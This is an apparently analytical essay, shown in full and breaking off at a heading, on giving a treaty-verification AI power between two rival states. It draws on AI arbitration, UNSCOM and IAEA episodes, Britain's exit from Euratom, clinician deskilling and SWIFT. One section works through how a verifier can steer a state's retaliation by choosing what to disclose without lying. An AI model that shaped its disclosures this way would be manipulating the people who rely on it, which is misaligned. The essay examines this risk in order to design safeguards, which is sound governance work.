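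The AI summarizes each side's case, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, according to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*. They therefore cannot tell whether the arbitrator reconsidered the case or made only minor corrections. A Canadian court has already set aside an award in another case for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no glaring errors. A and B could make it easier to detect by having their human officials publish the AI's draft with every final ruling.

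Both parties must agree to use the system, and demand was slow at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026. By early December, AAA-ICDR had opened it to commercial disputes of the same simple kind and reported that early construction cases had finished 20 to 25 percent faster. AAA-ICDR (2025) had announced at the launch that other industries, other types of case and larger claims would follow. It expects the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

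The institution has widened the AI's work by its own decision, but it cannot force anyone to use the AI, because the parties consent anew in each case. Under a treaty, A and B would consent once and then live with the AI's rulings for years. An arbitral award ordinarily binds only the parties to it, yet 1,500 old awards used as training data now influence the drafts in other people's disputes. Similarly, A and B could agree that the AI's rulings set no precedent, yet still give them that kind of influence by training the next model on them.

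### Keeping the last word, and what it costs

The AI could return unclear cases to the governments, which leaves the decision with A and B but is slow. Suppose companies send the AI 1,000 questions a week and it finds 2 percent of them unclear. If a joint commission can settle five of those 20 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. The commission could group similar questions, but it would probably still deadlock on the most valuable ones, because A and B disagree on those. Meanwhile, a company waits with idle chips or trains at its own risk, depending on the treaty's default. The AI would also still choose which cases to send, and so would an inspector agent that sorts training from ordinary use.

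Another remedy is to limit each ruling to its own case. Judgments of the International Court of Justice, for example, bind only the parties, and only in that particular case. The first limit wouldn't protect A and B, because they are the parties to every dispute. To remove precedent in practice, they would have to keep earlier rulings out of the AI's records and its training data. The AI would then have to decide every dispute about reinforcement learning without reference to earlier ones, and companies would have to wait for a new ruling each time. It might also reach different answers about the same kind of project, which would do little to build trust between the two states.

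Governments have also kept the right to overrule their interpreters. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, a commission of ministers from the United States, Canada and Mexico could issue interpretations that bound arbitrators. In July 2001, after investors had won cases on a broad reading of "fair and equitable treatment", the commission issued an interpretation that narrowed the phrase. One tribunal complained the next year that this looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. The World Trade Organization's members have a similar power, which requires a three-quarters majority, but have never used it.

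The North American governments could act because investors were suing all three, so they all wanted a narrow reading. A and B will sometimes share an interest like that. For example, both might want the cap to exclude small adjustments to customers' models. But a ruling on reinforcement learning helps one of them, and that state will refuse to overrule it. If the treaty instead required both states to confirm each ruling before it took effect, the losing state would refuse, and A could never be held to a ruling it disliked.

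As a compromise, the AI's ruling could settle the case at once but expire as a rule for other cases after 12 months unless both governments signed it. If the AI accepted the narrow reading, A would keep its model but would have to offer B something to make the reading permanent. This would return some bargaining power to the governments without leaving every dispute open. But the governments could still deadlock, and A's companies would have a strong reason to start as many large reinforcement learning runs as they could before the year was up.

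## What can a verifier do with every party's secrets?

Even if A and B kept the right to interpret every term of their treaty, their AI would have read the records of both countries' data centres. Those records would show how many chips each side owns, how often they fail and how fast each side's training methods are improving, and neither government would know all of that about the other. Access to this information gives a verifier power in four ways.

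The most obvious of these secrets are each side's strength and limits. In the first bargaining example, if B learned that A would accept anything above 0.5 of the prize, B could offer 0.51 and keep nearly all of the 0.2 that the two sides save by not fighting. A verifier that knows both sides' limits can decide who gets most of those savings by telling one side the other's limit.

A verifier can also change what B does by choosing what to reveal, without making a false statement, as a worked example below shows.

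A verifier has a separate advantage when it is the only one able to check a claim. Euronews (2026) reported that during peace talks between the United States and Iran in April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the two sides would have only "an illusion of an agreement" without his inspectors. He was probably right, but this also meant the negotiators could hardly finish a deal without his agency.

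Finally, a verifier's files are a target for anyone who wants the data. B's spies could learn what the AI knows by breaking into the verifier instead of dozens of A's data centres. Whoever breaks in gains the power that comes with the data, and the verifier may not know about the theft.

### How to steer B without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether someone can manipulate a perfectly rational listener who knows about the attempt. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its result honestly to a judge. The same numbers apply to A and B.

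Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is cheating in any given month, and retaliates whenever that estimate reaches 50 percent. If the AI reports nothing, B never retaliates. If the AI discloses everything, B retaliates in the 30 months out of 100 when A cheated.

Now suppose that whoever sets the AI's reporting rule wants B to retaliate as often as possible. The rule is to flag every month in which A cheats and three-sevenths of the months in which A complies. B knows the rule, and the AI follows it exactly. Over 100 months, the AI's reports look like this:

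| | A cheated | A complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the flagged months are real breaches, so a flag raises B's belief that A has breached to exactly 50 percent, and B retaliates. B retaliates in 60 months out of 100, although it knows that A complies in 70 of the 100.

Probability theory requires only that B's beliefs average to the 30 percent it started with, and they do: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The rule produces as much retaliation as that average allows by making B certain of A's innocence in the cleared months and just suspicious enough to retaliate in the rest.

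B gains nothing from this verifier. If B never retaliated, it would make the right choice in 70 months out of 100. If it follows the AI's flags, it is also right in 70 months, the 30 in which A violates the agreement and the 40 in which A complies and is not flagged. A also has less reason to comply, because it now suffers retaliation in 43 percent of the months in which it does.

A rule-setter who wanted peace could have the AI report nothing, and B would never retaliate. With the same files, a rule-setter can produce any rate of retaliation from 0 to 60 percent without the AI lying.

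Nobody would need to write such a strange rule. An AI might give each month a suspicion score and flag any month that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would add false alarms, and the company that lowered it could defend the change as caution.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The rule-setter commits to the rule in advance, and the AI reports whatever the rule produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit never does better than this, so 60 percent is an upper limit. A frozen AI with a published rule would fit this assumption well.
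- The rule-setter knows B's starting belief and its threshold. If B really started at 20 percent, the same flag would raise its belief only to 37 percent, and B would not retaliate even when A cheated. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who has this problem. Robertson finds that persuasion also fails if the prosecutor underestimates how much the judge fears losses.
- B retaliates when its belief is exactly 50 percent. This matters little, since flagging slightly fewer innocent months would push the belief just above the line.
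- A's behaviour does not change with the rule. If false flags led A to cheat more, the numbers would change.
- B has no other source of information.

B could check the flags against its own evidence, such as satellite images, but this protects B much better if the rule-setter does not know about the evidence. Suppose the images confirm A's compliance in half of the months in which it complies, and never wrongly show compliance when it cheats. B would then dismiss 15 of the 30 false flags, and the number of months in which it retaliates would fall from 60 to 45. But a rule-setter who knew about the satellites could flag 60 innocent months instead of 30. B would dismiss half of those flags and again retaliate in 60 months.

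A higher standard of proof also helps. When B starts below its threshold, the highest rate of retaliation anyone can produce is B's starting belief divided by the threshold. If B waited until it was 90 percent sure, it would retaliate in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one month in three, and only about 3 of every 33 retaliations would be mistakes. But a state that fears its rival will gain a lasting lead may not want to wait for that much proof, so A and B would do better to set the cut-off themselves.

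### American eavesdropping on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid what it could, using the same security services that protected Saddam Hussein. To find the weapons, inspectors therefore had to study the people who guarded him, as would any government that wanted to overthrow him.

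At first the inspectors did their own listening. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a former US marine and leading UNSCOM inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his colleagues worried that carrying the scanners was too dangerous, and the scanners were collecting a huge volume of material.

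The United States also installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that Washington had used UNSCOM's work to learn about those services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed the interception, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The administration had reportedly given Butler and his American deputy the information about weapons and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both the weapons and the regime. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler insisted his team had "absolutely not" helped anyone spy.

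A second operation was harder to defend. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that this operation, as the Post described it, had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, both denied any knowledge of it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but refused to say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

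The evidence for the first operation is very strong, because Washington admitted it. The account of the hidden antennas rests on unnamed officials and documents that the Post described. If that account is accurate, even an honest verifier cannot promise that nobody is using its equipment to spy.

These reports badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility, but they did not cause the breakdown in Iraq. Baghdad had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the December strikes and never went back.

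In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. UNMOVIC's organizational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most of its staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The plan allowed experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

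The plan also required intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to UNMOVIC. The Washington Institute reported that such intelligence went to just two people, the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence. But the plan let UNMOVIC tell governments what would particularly interest it, and an inspector's questions can reveal a lot about what the inspector has already found.

A and B could copy most of these rules. They could bar either government's employees from working on the AI, and let each state submit tips without receiving data in return. But staffing rules would not have exposed the antenna hidden in the camera equipment, and whichever state supplies the technicians who build, install and repair the AI's hardware will have a similar opportunity to hide something in it.

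### The IAEA and Iran since 2025

In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA told its member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. If the agency is right, Iran could have learned what the inspectors knew and what they had missed.

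On 12 June, the day the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, Iranian outlets published documents that they said showed Grossi had worked with Israeli officials since 2016. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) reported that the documents included a May 2016 request for an immediate meeting with Israel's envoy to the agency. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the agency at the time, not yet its head. Sources quoted by an Iranian news agency also said that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's classified communications to Israel.

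The published documents do not prove that. One appears to be a planning memo for a university panel discussion, according to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, and The Jerusalem Post judged some of the others to be public records. Both outlets are Israeli, so an Iranian reader may reasonably discount them. Even genuine records of meetings between diplomats would not show that anyone handed over inspection data.

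Iran has a better case when it complains of leaks to the press. An Iranian ambassador had protested earlier that journalists obtained the agency's confidential reports before their release, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. Journalists still obtain them, as Reuters did when it said it had seen the confidential report of November 2026. The agency's staff may not be the source, because member governments also receive the reports.

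Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA said that a few days before the first strikes, inspectors had verified more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. It cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The accusations of spying added to Iran's distrust, but plainly less than the bombing did.

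Some Iranian officials called Grossi a Mossad agent, and the newspaper Kayhan demanded his execution. In October 2025, Grossi rejected the claim that one of his reports had led to the war, saying it contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones (UNifeed, *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER*, 2025).

Cooperation partly recovered and then shrank again. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. An accord between Iran and the United States in June 2026 recognized the agency's role, but Iran denied making any new commitments on inspections, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

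In November 2026, Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the agency had not entered the bombed sites since the strikes and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December the agency had no inspectors in the country.

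Iran has a real security reason to keep inspectors out of a bombed site, because they would find out what had survived, and an attacker would want to know that before striking again. But Iran also gains from keeping them out, because other governments must now guess where the uranium is. A state that can shut out the only body able to check its claims takes over much of that body's power.

### What is known about the agency's software

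Some critics of the war also blame the IAEA's analysis software, MOSAIC. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon*, calls it a tool created by Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for intelligence agencies. ZNetwork's *Palantir's shadow war on Iran* says MOSAIC is based on the company's predictive-policing software and could make innocent Iranians targets.

The IAEA (2018) gives a different account of MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology), a €41 million project that ran from 2015 to 2018. It says the project employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications for planning inspections, processing states' declarations and storing records. The project also raised the number of open-source items the agency collects from tens of thousands a year to 140 million. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*,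 by IAEA employees Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes the applications as custom-developed, with controls on who can see what.

Neither account mentions Palantir, but that does not rule out a licensed component. ZNetwork quotes a Bloomberg report on software that maps links between people, places and nuclear material. The agency's use of software to gather and sort information on a very large scale is therefore well documented. There is no comparable public evidence that Palantir created all of MOSAIC, or that the software produced the findings on Iran or selected targets.

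Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) reports Grossi's answer to such claims, which is that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines". A and B could not say that about an AI verifier. They would have to show how the AI reached each finding and who could see its files, or face the same suspicions.

### Could the AI keep secrets, or forget them?

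The best reply to this is that a third party who keeps secrets can help both sides, as the confidential mediator did in the model by Hörner and colleagues. Confidentiality also improves inspections. The panel that reviewed UNSCOM's work told the UN Security Council that governments would probably share more information with a body whose security they trusted. An AI might do better than a human inspector, because A and B could erase its memory of what it had read.

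This reply holds only if the erasure is complete, covering the AI's working memory, logs, backups and any copy that a technician or a hidden device has made. Even if engineers can achieve that, A and B would also need to be able to check it. Butler could honestly deny knowing about the antennas in his cameras, but his denial was no evidence that the cameras had none.

The AI's reports would also have to reveal little. If B could choose its own questions, it could work out how many chips A owns, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number up to a million. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

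Forgetting would not stop the manipulation in the persuasion example. The rule needs no memory, so an AI could erase everything at the end of each month and still flag three-sevenths of the innocent months. The reply therefore also requires A and B to control the reporting rule themselves. Forgetting would not give B another way to check what the AI told it, either.

The AI would also be worse at its job if it forgot everything. The Western powers' complaint about Iran is that the IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of where the uranium is. If the AI counted 100,000 chips in A's data centres in March and then erased the count, it could not notice in April that 5,000 were missing. A could not properly appeal against a false finding either, because the evidence would be gone.

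A and B could instead keep a short sealed record containing only the chip counts and the evidence behind each finding, and require a key from each state to open it. A spy would then have far less to steal. But if the AI wrongly accused B, A could block B's appeal by withholding its key, so the two states would need to let a tribunal open the record without A's consent.

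## Could states still leave once they rely on the AI?

B could respond to a manipulated cut-off or a stolen secret by leaving the agreement. Treaties usually make this legally simple. A state can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and either party could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six. But a few months will not be enough for B to rebuild monitoring it has let lapse.

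### How much harm B would put up with

B would lose its analysts to other jobs. Its sensors would also become less useful as A built a new generation of data centres, and its engineers wouldn't develop new ones because the AI would already be supplying the answers.

A simple model shows how this changes B's choice. Suppose B looks ten years ahead. Let h be the harm that the AI's rulings do to B each year, and r the number of years B would need to rebuild its monitoring. While it rebuilds, B runs a yearly risk worth 3, such as a 3 percent chance that A secretly gains a lead that would cost B 100. B should leave if:

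10 × h > 3 × r

If B could rebuild in one year, it would lose 3 by leaving, so it would tolerate at most 0.3 of harm a year. If rebuilding took five years, it would lose 15 by leaving and would tolerate up to 1.5 a year. B has the same legal right to withdraw in both cases, but in the second the AI, or whoever influences it, could do five times as much harm a year before B left.

The limit rises further if other countries base their export rules on the AI's findings. Suppose B would also lose 2 a year in chip imports until its new system was running. Its yearly loss while rebuilding would then be 5, and if rebuilding took five years, B would tolerate harm of up to 2.5 a year. A short-sighted government would tolerate even more. If it looked only four years ahead, it would expect A to go unwatched for that whole time, so even without the lost imports it would stay unless the harm exceeded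 3 a year.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the harm stops on the day B leaves, but it does put a value on upkeep. If upkeep held B's rebuilding time at one year instead of five, the harm B might have to accept would fall by up to 1.2 a year. However, while the AI behaves well, a finance ministry would see no benefit from this spending.

### Britain leaves Euratom

The closest real case is Britain's departure from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Britain had been a member since 1973. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018), Euratom ran the central accounting system for nuclear material at all British civil sites under safeguards. At large sites, it also used its own cameras, seals and measuring equipment.

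Britain voted to leave the European Union (EU) in June 2016. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, had made no plans for leaving Euratom, because it was not yet clear that leaving the EU meant leaving Euratom too. The government gave notice to leave both in March 2017.

That October, Mina Golshan, the ONR official in charge of the new system, told members of Parliament that Britain had not needed to build its own capacity because it belonged to Euratom. Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* (2017) shows that she had recruited four people so far. She needed another 10 to 12 inspectors to meet Britain's international obligations and around 20 to match Euratom, and few people had the right expertise. She said it was unrealistic to expect the new system to meet Euratom's standards on the first day.

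ONR therefore planned to meet the international obligations from 29 March 2019 and to match Euratom by the end of 2020 (ONR, 2019). Golshan called even the later deadline a "tall order", according to the BBC's *The UK's race to get its own nuclear inspectors*. ONR thought it could train a specialist as an inspector in 12 to 18 months, while the Institute for Government put the training time at five years.

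By July 2018, the Office for Nuclear Regulation had 14 recruits in training. But Golshan and a colleague told the Select Committee on the European Union that it had missed a deadline for buying the computer system it would use to report to the IAEA, and that its fallback was to do the calculations by hand (*The Office for Nuclear Regulation's Brexit preparedness*, 2018).

Britain also had to replace the agreements that depended on Euratom's work. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA included Euratom as a party and would become void when Britain left, so Britain signed a new one in June 2018. American law prohibits nuclear cooperation with countries that have no safeguards, and Japan, Australia and Canada refuse it as a matter of policy. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an impact assessment by the business department (BEIS), warned that without a new regime the parts of the industry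 that relied on trade could no longer operate. These included the power stations that supplied about a fifth of Britain's electricity.

ONR met its first deadline, with 14 inspectors in post and a working computer system by March 2019. The withdrawal agreement then kept Euratom's inspectors at work until the end of 2020. For more than a year, ONR's accountants processed the same reports as Euratom and compared the results, according to DWP's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2020), a minister's letter to the House of Lords. By October 2020, ONR had 22 specialists. It took over from Euratom on 31 December, four and a half years after the referendum.

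The new system was expensive compared with membership. BEIS estimated that ONR would spend about £28 million over four financial years to build it, and between £8.6 million and £10.5 million a year to run it. Britain's share of Euratom's safeguards budget had been between £3.3 million and £4.9 million a year. These sums are small for an industry of that size, but before the referendum an official would have struggled to justify paying for a national system as well.

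The energy department's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) concluded that the new regime had broadly met its aims. When the department asked operators and ONR whether it was as effective as Euratom's, 55 percent called it "moderately successful" and 33 percent "very successful", percentages that would fit only nine respondents. The IAEA's conclusions are better evidence, and the agency has reached them for Britain without interruption. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20 on-site inspections that year and says that Britain met all its international obligations. However, Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* reports that Parliament was still debating the removal of leftover transition rules in June 2026.

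The British case is encouraging, but B would have a much harder time. Euratom was a friendly body that kept working until its replacement was ready, and ONR already had inspectors and legal powers at the same sites. Britain also had to account only for its own material, whereas B would have to find out what was happening inside a rival's data centres. The case also doesn't show how much harm would drive a state out, because Britain left Euratom as a consequence of leaving the European Union, and the minister responsible agreed that Euratom had done a good job.

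Britain could have kept more of its own safeguards capacity while it was a member of Euratom. Golshan told Parliament that Finland's regulator still saw itself as responsible for assuring its government about safeguards, even though Finland was a member.

### Do experts lose their skills?

In the model, the rebuilding time depends on hiring and equipment, but the experts who remain may also get worse at their jobs. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The paper studied four Polish centres after doctors there began using an AI system that helps find growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy.

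The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from before and after its introduction. The Decoder reported that 19 experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

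Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was partly to blame, according to Rogelberg (2025). However, the study was observational, and the patients or the workload might have changed over the same period in ways that the adjustments for age and sex did not capture. It also covered only one AI system. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with such systems.

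There is much less evidence about the officials who would check a treaty. They might do better than the doctors, because a government that distrusts its rival has a strong motive to stay alert. But the Polish doctors were still doing colonoscopies every week, while an analyst whom B had moved to another job would get no practice, and A's chips and training methods would have changed by the time the analyst returned.

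### States that leave, and what they keep

States do leave treaties, and the most powerful ones have usually kept the means to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but both kept their own satellites. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, based on its own intelligence, and in 2019 it left the treaty. It had also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

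This is the best evidence against the idea that A and B would become trapped. Great powers want satellites and spies for many reasons besides arms control, so they would probably keep them even if an AI verifier worked perfectly. But specialists who can tell from computing records whether a data centre is training a model would have little other use for the skill, so a government looking for savings would find them easier to cut than satellites.

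Weaker states can also leave, as long as they did not need the treaty to monitor other states. When North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it lost no information about its enemies, because it was the one being inspected. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, six months after giving notice. That treaty has no standing inspectorate, so they had no monitoring to replace.

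Leaving is harder for a weaker state that relies on the verifier for information about a stronger neighbour. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures. The United States left in 2020, arguing among other things that its satellites were better. Most of its European allies had far fewer satellites, or none, and many wanted the treaty to survive.

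Such a state could buy commercial satellite images, but the seller's government may interfere. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images it supplied through a government programme. A weak state could also ask for help in building its own system. The IAEA, for example, runs an advisory service that helps states, on request, to establish and maintain their national accounting of nuclear material (IAEA, 2021). But if A and B's AI offered similar help to smaller members, those members would be learning from the AI how to check it.

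### Keeping a way out

The simplest remedy is to require each state to maintain its own capacity. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that safeguards agreements require each state to establish and maintain its own system of accounting for nuclear material. But Britain could satisfy this rule without having the capacity itself, because Euratom served as its system. A and B should therefore specify that no joint body, including the AI, can perform this duty for them.

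States could also require regular audits, in which national analysts recheck a random sample of the AI's findings without first seeing its answers. If 2 percent of the findings were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one error 87 percent of the time. The analysts would get practice even in years when they found no errors. But B's analysts cannot recheck a finding about A without reading A's secret records. They could freely audit findings about B's own data centres, which would maintain their skills, but they would learn nothing about A.

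Sharing the raw data with both states would solve that problem, as it did under Open Skies, but A would have to expose the secrets that the AI was supposed to protect. The states could compromise by sharing only less sensitive records, such as each site's power use and chip deliveries. If B left, it would then start with several years of useful history, though it would still need people who could interpret the records.

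B's fallback system wouldn't have to be as good as the AI. Golshan aimed first for the minimum that Britain's obligations required, and B could do the same by looking only for very large breaches. A run ten times over the cap, finished in the same 116 days, would need about 100,000 chips and probably more than 100 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide from satellites. If this crude monitoring cut the yearly risk during a five-year rebuild from 3 to 1, B would tolerate at most 0.5 of harm a year before leaving, down from 1.5.

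The two states could test all this with exit drills. For one month a year, the AI would keep recording but withhold its findings, while each government judged the other's compliance with its own resources. They would then compare their judgments with the AI's findings. A could not safely use the month to cheat, because the AI would report the breach at the end. ONR's parallel running with Euratom was in effect such a drill, and ONR used what it learned to improve its computer system. A yearly drill may not be enough, though, if skills fade as quickly as the Polish study suggests.

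A right to continued service during withdrawal might help more than any of these. Suppose B loses 1 unit a year to the AI's bad rulings and needs five years to rebuild its own monitoring. Over ten years, B loses 10 units by staying and 15 by leaving at once. If the AI must keep watching A while B rebuilds, B loses 5 units to bad rulings before it can leave safely. That is better than staying as long as B loses less than 5 units from the rebuilding itself. Britain had this advantage, because Euratom's inspectors stayed until ONR was ready. The right would not help B in an emergency, such as a false finding that cut off its chips next month.

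B would also need other countries to accept its new system. However good its inspectors were, its companies could not import chips from a country whose export rules recognized only the AI's findings. To avoid this, B could ask its trading partners from the start to also accept equivalent findings from a national inspectorate. They would have little reason to refuse while the AI was new, but after relying on it for ten years they might not want to evaluate a substitute.

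## How did SWIFT, a neutral payment-messaging network, become a sanctions tool?

Most banks that send money abroad rely on SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a company based near Brussels. Banks founded it to make payments faster and safer, and it describes itself as neutral. Yet the United States has used its records to trace terrorists' money, and the EU has ordered it to cut off more than 100 Russian banks. A and B should study how that happened before they decide where to put their AI.

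### What SWIFT does

SWIFT carries instructions between banks but does not hold or move any money. Suppose an importer in Istanbul owes 50,000 euros to a machine maker in Munich. The importer's bank, which keeps a euro account at a German bank, sends a SWIFT message asking the German bank to pay the machine maker from that account. The German bank then changes the balances in its own books. SWIFT delivers the message securely and confirms who sent it.

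SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. It says about 2,400 financial institutions own it and elect its 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10, a group of rich countries, oversee it, led by Belgium's. Since 2012 they have also shared information with a wider forum that, according to SWIFT, includes the central banks of China and Russia. Their oversight mainly concerns security and reliability, so Russia's seat in the forum gave it no veto over sanctions.

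### Why almost every bank joined

In the early 1970s, banks arranged foreign payments by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system and hoped to sell it to others. Its competitors did not want to depend on a rival's system, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

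A messaging network becomes more useful to each bank as others join. SWIFT had about 500 users in 1977, or roughly 125,000 possible pairs. By 2016 it had about 11,000 users and more than 60 million possible pairs. A bank that wanted to leave for a better system would have had to persuade the banks it dealt with to move too.

Regulators then added to this dependence. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997, the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and made it open its network. The decision was a reasonable way to protect La Poste, but it also brought in more institutions.

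### American access to the records

Governments noticed the value of SWIFT's records early. In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records. Farrell and Newman explain that SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of the records at a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT complied, and the programme stayed secret until the New York Times revealed it on 23 June 2006.

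Many Europeans objected, and at the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped using its United States data center to store messages between European banks. Washington then needed an agreement with the EU to keep its access. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010 but accepted a revised one in July, under which the EU's police agency checks each American request. Moving the records gave European governments a say over American access, but they let it continue, partly because they wanted to share in what the Americans found.

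### Iran, cut off twice

Iran had 19 banks and another 25 institutions on SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012, the American pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. On 2 February, the US Senate Banking Committee adopted a text that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for continuing to serve Iranian banks.

In March, under American pressure and with its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, the EU adopted Regulation 267/2012, which banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT says it had to comply because it is a Belgian company. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called disconnecting banks "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". SWIFT had little commercial reason to fight the ban, because Iran's 44 institutions made up about 0.4 percent of its users.

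Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in July 2015. The EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them.

The second cut-off is harder to reconcile with SWIFT's neutrality. In May 2018, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal, and his administration threatened to restore the restrictions on Iran's use of SWIFT. The EU stayed in the deal, and in August it forbade European companies to comply with the returning American sanctions. No European law now required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, but it suspended some of them in November.

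SWIFT calls this step "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the wider financial system. Farrell and Newman describe it as a response to the American threat, which is much more plausible. European law forbade compliance at the time, so SWIFT could hardly have said so. SWIFT also maintains that it "has no authority to make sanctions decisions", but it came very close to making one in November 2018.

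### Russia, from seven banks to more than 100

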